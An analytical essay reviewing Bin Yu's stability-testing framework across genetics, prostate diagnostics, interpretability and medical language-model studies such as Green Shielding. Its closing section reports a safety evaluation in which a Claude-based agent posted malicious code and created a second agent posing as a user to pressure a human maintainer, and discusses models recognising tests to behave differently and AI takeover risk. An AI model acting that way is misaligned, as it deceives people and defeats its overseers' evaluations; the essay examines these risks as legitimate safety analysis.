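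The forest classified only 55% of people correctly, when guessing would get 50%. That was the best result among the algorithms tested, but nobody would trust the model based on its test score. Murdoch and colleagues had written that interpretations of a weak model may still be useful, provided researchers check them externally, for example with another experiment.

The team did so by silencing genes in lab-grown heart muscle cells, some healthy and some with a mutation that causes the disease. In healthy cells, silencing IGF1R reduced the median cell size by 6.6%, silencing CCDC141 had no effect, and silencing both reduced it by 9.3%, more than the sum of the separate effects. In diseased cells the reductions were 5.3%, 3.2% and 8.5%, so the combined effect equals the sum. Wang and colleagues report that their statistical test rejected simple addition in both kinds of cell, but the medians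 show an interaction only in the healthy ones.

In her 2025 Waterloo slides, Yu puts the success rate of the gene-silencing experiments at four out of five, or 80%. With only five trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. She does not list the five experiments. The 2023 preprint covers the silencing of three single genes and two pairs, and four of those five tests shrank healthy cells, which may be what she counted.

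Yu attributes the success to a realistic accounting of uncertainty, which she says leads to fewer false positives. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The team compared silenced cells with cells that received scrambled RNA, which shows that these genes affect cell size. To show that stability checks improved the choice of genes, the team would also have needed to silence genes chosen by a conventional method and count the successes. Yu says her group's method found many more genes with known links to the disease than conventional methods did, but this comparison relies on existing databases. One of the three confirmed genes, TTN, was already well known for its role in heart muscle disease. IGF1R is a more impressive find because none of the variants the team linked to it had reached significance in the standard screens.

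The final version, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), claims only that interactions among the three genes modify cell growth. Kay (2026), in *Behind the Science*, an article for Stanford's medical school, goes further and says the study established epistasis as a key driver of cardiac hypertrophy. The evidence for that is weaker, because the people in the genetic analysis came from a general population sample of one ancestry, and the researchers had no second large cohort with both scans and genetic data in which to repeat the analysis.

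### A shorter prostate test

Yu's other main medical example has a clearer practical result. MyProstateScore2.0 is a urine test that measures 18 genes to predict high-grade prostate cancer, so that men without high-grade cancer can avoid a biopsy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tried to simplify the test in *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* (2025).

Tang and colleagues had samples from 761 men and 54 candidate genes. They prepared the data in four ways, fitted nine kinds of model, and dropped the three that predicted worst. The remaining six models, four versions of the data and ten random splits gave 240 rankings of the genes. Models that predicted about equally well sometimes differed in which genes they ranked as important, and the researchers write that it was unclear which model's interpretation to trust. They therefore kept the six genes that ranked high most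 consistently, and added a seventh as a reference for the measurements.

Two investigators then tested the finished model on 743 men from 11 other centres, whose data the rest of the team had not seen. If one man has high-grade cancer and another does not, the new, shorter test gives the first man the higher score 78.4% of the time. The 18-gene test does so 80.7% of the time, and an older two-gene test 73.7%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of high-grade cancers, the shorter test would avoid a biopsy for 318 of every 1,000 men without such a cancer, compared with 370 for the 18-gene test. This difference disappears when doctors also know the size of the prostate.

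Yu's slides give the saving as half in one place and 55% in another. Tang and colleagues give neither figure in their article and say only that data collection costs substantially less. Going from 18 genes to seven cuts the number by 61%. Tang and colleagues also tested an eight-gene version, which cuts it by just under 56%, so the 55% may refer to genes rather than money.

This study makes part of the comparison missing from the heart study. On held-out samples from the original cohort, genes chosen by averaging over models and versions of the data predicted better than genes chosen by any single model. But the team tested only the stability-based panels on the outside patients, so the advantage remains unconfirmed there. Data preparation changed the results by at most 0.02, while the choice of model could change them by 0.109 on the same scale. Stability checks were useful here mainly for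 choosing between models that disagreed.

### Readable models or validated ones

Rudin would probably approve of the prostate test, a simple equation using six genes and six facts about the patient. She argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. Her group had predicted reoffending with a few short rules about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

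Adaptive wavelet distillation supports her position more than it supports those who explain black boxes. Ha and colleagues cite her article, and their small model predicts better than the network, so it is a readable replacement for the network and can hardly be a faithful description of it. But they needed the network to find the small model. The method also suits signals and maps with a fairly simple structure, and nobody has replaced a large language model with a model of 30 coefficients.

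In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. He would rather regulators demanded careful evidence that a system is accurate for a specified use. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warn that a heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area mattered to a model's output, but not what in that area mattered, so a doctor may make a reassuring guess. They consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults, but a poor basis for trusting an individual decision.

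Yu shares London's insistence on evidence, and her term "descriptive accuracy" covers much of what worries Ghassemi and her co-authors. But interpretation can sometimes catch problems that validation misses, and it is most valuable where good outside tests are hardest to get. The cosmology network learned from simulated universes, and Ha and colleagues feared that it might rely on numerical quirks of the simulation. A test set from the same simulation would contain the same quirks. Cosmologists could check that the model was using peaks by looking at its filters. London could reply that the model should be validated on outside data. That is usually possible in medicine, as the prostate study shows, but cosmologists cannot look up the true density of matter to score a model.

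In their 2025 paper, Rewolinski and Yu take a position between the two camps. They write that some applications may suit black-box predictions because performance matters most, while others may need a transparent process even if it is less accurate. They put the decision rule for children's head injuries in the second group, because a doctor has to apply it quickly and explain to a family why their child isn't getting a scan. Yu generally recommends combining several good models, but here she and Rewolinski accept a single small tree because a combination would be harder to use. They offer no general test for deciding which group an application belongs to.

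### Language models

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2025), Aliyah Hsu, Yu and colleagues adapted contextual decomposition to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. They used it to find circuits, small sets of components that together perform a task, and cut the search from hours to seconds. On three standard tasks, their circuits closely matched those that other researchers had worked out by hand. This comparison is a good check, but it is possible only for behaviours simple enough that people have already traced them.

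Another project on Yu's 2025 list of case studies, generative causal testing, found new areas of the brain related to speech. The researchers use a language model to turn a predictive model of brain activity into a short verbal explanation, and then to write new text that should activate the area if the explanation is right. As in the heart study, they test the interpretation with an experiment, here using brain scans to see whether the text activates the area.

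Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has meanwhile become less ambitious about complete explanations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work that it could test on current ones. One of Nanda's reasons was a safety study at Anthropic in which a simple intervention on a model's internal activations worked better than complex methods. He wants researchers to judge their methods on concrete tasks connected to safety, which is close to what Yu means by relevancy.

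Anthropic also applies its methods to real models, and reports that doing so makes it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. In one study, its researchers trained its Claude model to translate the model's own internal activity into text that people can read.

These translations do well on Yu's criterion of relevancy, since anyone can read a sentence. Her criterion of descriptive accuracy is harder to establish, because a fluent sentence can misdescribe the model's activity. One way to check is to alter that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the sentence implies, much as Yu's collaborators silenced a gene to see whether the cell would shrink.

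## What stability testing adds to the safe deployment of language models

On a slide from her 2025 Waterloo talk, Yu calls PCS a "practical prerequisite" for trustworthy AI and AI alignment. Most of her work argues for the first claim, and in the talk's abstract she calls trustworthy measures of uncertainty indispensable to trustworthy AI. She does not argue separately for the claim about alignment, which appears on the same line of the slide as interpretable machine learning and causal conclusions.

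A modest version of the claim is easy to defend: PCS would make claims about alignment more credible, though it would not make any system better aligned. Anyone who reports that a model is aligned has used particular prompts and a particular way of grading the answers, and a colleague could reasonably have chosen others. As with any other measurement, PCS would test whether the result holds under those other choices.

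### Choices the hospital cannot see

PCS is hard to apply to language models in practice because the people who make most of the judgment calls work for a different organisation from the people who must deal with the consequences. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (Alaa and Yu, 2024) describes this problem in medicine. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on very broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. In an ordinary clinical study, one team frames the question, cleans the data and fits the model, so it can go back and try different choices. With a foundation model, a technology company chooses and filters the training data before anybody has named a medical question. The hospital then gets limited access to a product that the company keeps updating. The hospital's analysts see neither the training data nor the model's internal parameters,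 so they cannot vary the company's choices or even list them.

Alaa and Yu sort their recommendations by the three principles. For predictability, they want tests suited to the task. Accuracy on held-out cases suits a model that predicts a single outcome, but hospitals also use language models to summarise records and draft notes, where it is harder to define a right answer. Alaa and Yu ask developers to disclose their data, algorithms and release criteria, much as drug companies submit information to the US Food and Drug Administration, and to keep adding to a collection of awkward cases. They also want academic and citizen researchers to probe new models before release and monitor them afterwards.

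On computability, they note that a hospital can rarely afford to retrain a large model to find out what one choice changed. They propose using public computing programmes that comply with American patient-privacy rules, and well-checked medical simulations. For stability, they ask developers to vary each judgment call as far as computing resources allow, record the effect and pass the record on. They also ask hospitals to report how much their own prompts alter the output. These steps should let researchers test the null hypothesis that the model does not significantly improve patients' outcomes or inform clinical decisions.

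Alaa and Yu offer no experiment to support these proposals, and the most important ones depend on companies with commercial reasons to keep their choices private. Alaa and Yu reply that disclosure would earn customers' trust and eventually their money. Even a willing developer could not test as many alternatives as Yu and Barter did when they prepared the house-price data in 336 ways, because that would mean training a leading language model 336 times.

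Users can still vary the prompt with almost no effort. Rewolinski and Yu advise data analysts who consult a chatbot to put the same question to several systems, rephrase it, and check the answer against a reliable outside source. They expect the details of this advice to date within a few years but its spirit to last. The outside source is the most valuable of these checks, because rival models are trained on much of the same text and can make the same error. Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

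### Green Shielding

In *Green Shielding*, a paper Yu co-wrote, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much ordinary wording matters. They divide AI safety into "AI Safety I", which covers catastrophic and worst-case risks, and "AI Safety II", which covers routine risks to ordinary users. Researchers typically look for the first kind of risk by red-teaming, or attacking a model with hostile inputs. Ordinary users aren't trying to attack the model, but they may describe the same problem in very different ways.

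Li and colleagues eventually want language models to have something like the instruction manuals that come with other products. Developers already warn that their models make mistakes, but the warning does not help users decide which answers to doubt or how to ask better questions. Li and colleagues propose three criteria for collecting the evidence a manual would need. The tasks should come from real use (context), the scoring should reflect what matters in the task (utility), and the changes in wording should be ones that real users make (elicitation). They tie context and utility to predictability, and elicitation to stability.

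They began with a pilot on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 949 diagnostic questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA. They removed the multiple-choice options, then changed one feature of each question at a time.

| Change to the question | Items whose correctness changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.9% |
| Answer options restored | 28.3% | 82.1% |
| User rejects the model's usual answer | 31.6% | 49.2% |
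| User suggests another answer and asks if the model agrees | 22.3% | 76.4% |
| Symptom history removed | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Test results removed | 14.6% | 51.3% |
| Urgent, anxious tone | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| First person | 15.2% | 59.6% |

The answer options added 22 points, so exam scores may overstate how well a model would diagnose patients, who don't arrive with a list of candidate diagnoses. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, the options added only 3.9 points. The figures for a misleading belief imply that about 21% of items went from right to wrong and about 10% from wrong to right. Some answers were corrected because the added sentence always contradicted the model's usual answer, even when that answer was wrong.

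Other rows are weaker evidence of instability. Removing the symptom history takes away information, so a good doctor's answer would change too. Using an anxious tone or the first person changed whether the answer was correct on about one item in seven but barely changed overall accuracy. Li and colleagues ran the model at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, and they don't report how often correctness changes when the same question is repeated. Some of the apparent effect of tone may be this ordinary variation. Rewolinski and Yu had made the equivalent comparison in the head-injury study.

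### Patients' own words

For the main study, Li and colleagues took 2,697 questions patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation service. Nearly all were in the first person, and many mixed symptoms with worries and requests for treatment. A language model rewrote each one as a short clinical description in the third person, ending with a request for the most likely diagnosis. A second check compared the medical facts in the two versions. The researchers gave both versions to five models, five times each.

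They scored the answers against three reference lists for each patient: all plausible diagnoses, the highly likely ones, and the safety-critical ones that a doctor would want to rule out quickly. Plausibility is the share of the model's diagnoses that appear on the plausible list. The two coverage measures are the share of the highly likely list and the share of the safety-critical list that the model mentions.

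In a hypothetical case, a patient writes about chest pain. The plausible causes are reflux and muscle strain, which are highly likely; a heart attack and a blood clot in the lung, which are safety-critical; and an ulcer and pneumonia. A model lists reflux, muscle strain, an ulcer, a heart attack and asthma. Four of its five suggestions are plausible (80%), and they include both highly likely conditions (100%) and one of the two safety-critical ones (50%). When the patient's message is reworded, the model lists only reflux and an ulcer. Plausibility rises to 100%, but coverage of the highly likely conditions falls to 50% and coverage of the safety-critical ones falls to zero.

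The real results changed in the same direction for every model. Each cell shows the score on the patients' own words, then the score after rewording.

| Source of answer | Plausibility | Highly likely covered | Safety-critical covered | Diagnoses per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.53 → 3.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.48 → 3.42 |
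| Gemini-3-flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.62 → 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.63 → 3.50 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.73 → 3.55 |
| Doctors' replies | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 2.18 |

Rewording also removed most of the differences between the models. Their coverage of dangerous conditions ranged from 27% to 44% on the patients' own words, but only from 25% to 29% on the tidy versions. This is good support for the criterion of context, because a hospital that compared the models on tidy case descriptions would have missed how differently they respond to patients.

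The tidy versions also changed how the models answered. With the patients' own words, 59% to 95% of answers included a statement that there was too little information to settle the diagnosis. After rewording, only 14% to 23% did. The share of diagnoses accompanied by unsupported claims about the patient rose from 24–48% to 70–77%. Li and colleagues describe this change as more cautious behaviour, but it seems more natural to read it as less cautious. Perhaps the change occurs because a neat case description resembles an exam question, which has a definite answer.

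Li and colleagues print their prompts in full, and these contain a possible confound. Every reworded question asks for "the most likely diagnosis", whereas patients often ask what could be wrong. A request for one diagnosis invites a shorter list, which covers less. Li and colleagues also tried partial rewordings, and found that tidying the content alone changed little, while tidying the format or the tone changed more. To isolate the effect of the final question, they would need to add it to the patients' own words and change nothing else. Either explanation supports their general claim that wording matters, but the two lead to different advice, because a patient can change the question much more easily than the state of mind in which it was written.

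### What the scores leave out

Three language models wrote the reference lists, and a diagnosis went on a list if at least two models agreed on it. Two clinicians then checked the lists for 50 questions. Both found something missing from 20% of the safety-critical lists, and at least one did for 56%. They seldom agreed that a list contained a mistake. The coverage percentages are therefore uncertain as absolute figures, but the comparison between wordings is more reliable because both versions of a question share the same references.

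The companies that made the three reference models also made four of the five models under test, which could have favoured their products. Any advantage was probably small, since the fifth model, from DeepSeek, came third on both coverage measures when it answered the patients' own words.

The doctors' replies had the lowest coverage. Li and colleagues suggest that doctors prioritize the leading possibilities and see no need to name the rest. The scoring also ignores advice, so a reply that sent a patient to an emergency department without naming a condition would score zero. A longer list is not necessarily a safer answer, and the study does not test whether patients end up better off, which is the question Alaa and Yu cared about.

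Each test also consisted of one message and one reply. Many of the patients had left out facts that a doctor would ask for, and Li and colleagues accept that a clarifying question would often be better than any diagnosis. Four of the five models were small, cheap versions even at the time, and newer models have superseded all five. The exact percentages are probably out of date, and the trade-off may have changed too.

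Yu calls Green Shielding a framework for "safeguarding users of AI" in the abstract that Florida State University published for her November 2026 lecture. So far it has measured a hazard, and the guidance that would protect users has yet to be written and tested. Li and colleagues decline to call either wording better, because the right balance depends on the user and the risk. When they instructed the models to consider dangerous conditions, coverage of those conditions rose, but GPT-4.1-mini's average list on the reworded questions grew from 3.76 diagnoses to 8.42, which they thought made it much less useful.

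### Right once and right every time

Stronger models still give inconsistent answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

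Much of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The fall still matters to anyone who wants to run a task unattended. Kelly and colleagues included a seed question only if at least one model in their trial panel had failed it, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which limits how far the result applies to a patient typing out symptoms.

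Their test is stricter than the one in Green Shielding in one useful respect. Answers must be both correct and consistent, so a model cannot do well by repeating the same mistake. This works because anyone can check the correct answer by counting the mugs. With a vague message about a stomach ache, two clinicians may disagree on the right answer.

### Systems that recognise a test

Some researchers think the gravest danger lies elsewhere. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and run affairs on Earth as humans do now, and that people could no more stop them than a private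 citizen could stop the US military.

On this view, the problem starts with training that rewards answers people like. A system that earns high ratings has learned to produce such answers, but it may have done so in pursuit of a goal its developers never intended. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts Christiano's example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software site to complete a task, then set up a second agent that posed as a user and urged the human maintainer to accept the code. Better phrasing of the task might have prevented this, but it is worrying that the agent tried to deceive a human who was in its way.

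Stability tests could even give false comfort about such a system. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour in use. Recent models show signs of recognising tests. A capable system with the wrong goals would have good reason to answer sensibly under every rewording, and the more capable it was, the more stable its answers would look. PCS assumes that test cases fairly represent future ones, and such a system could break that assumption on purpose.

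Li and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They say that Green Shielding complements red-teaming, which is true for ordinary risks. A model that withstands all red-teaming may still leave a heart attack off its list of possible diagnoses because of how the patient wrote, and red-teamers would have no reason to look for that failure.

The reply does not extend to Christiano's worry. "AI Safety I" combines two problems, people who misuse a model and a model that pursues the wrong goals, and red-teaming mainly addresses misuse. Red-teamers and Green Shielding researchers both judge a model by its responses to their prompts, so a system that could recognise their tests could pass both kinds of test. Evidence from inside the model might help. Yu (2026) argued in a September talk, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, that interpretation methods need their own principled evaluation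 if they are to make deployment safer.

Stability testing could still help here if researchers chose a different perturbation. They could keep the task the same and vary the signs that it is a test, for instance by setting it once in an obvious evaluation and once in what looks like a real company's files, and then measure whether the model's behavior changes. Real patients' messages are a small step in this direction, since they come from actual use and so look like it. A change in behavior would be strong evidence of a problem, but consistent behavior would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have detected that both versions were tests.
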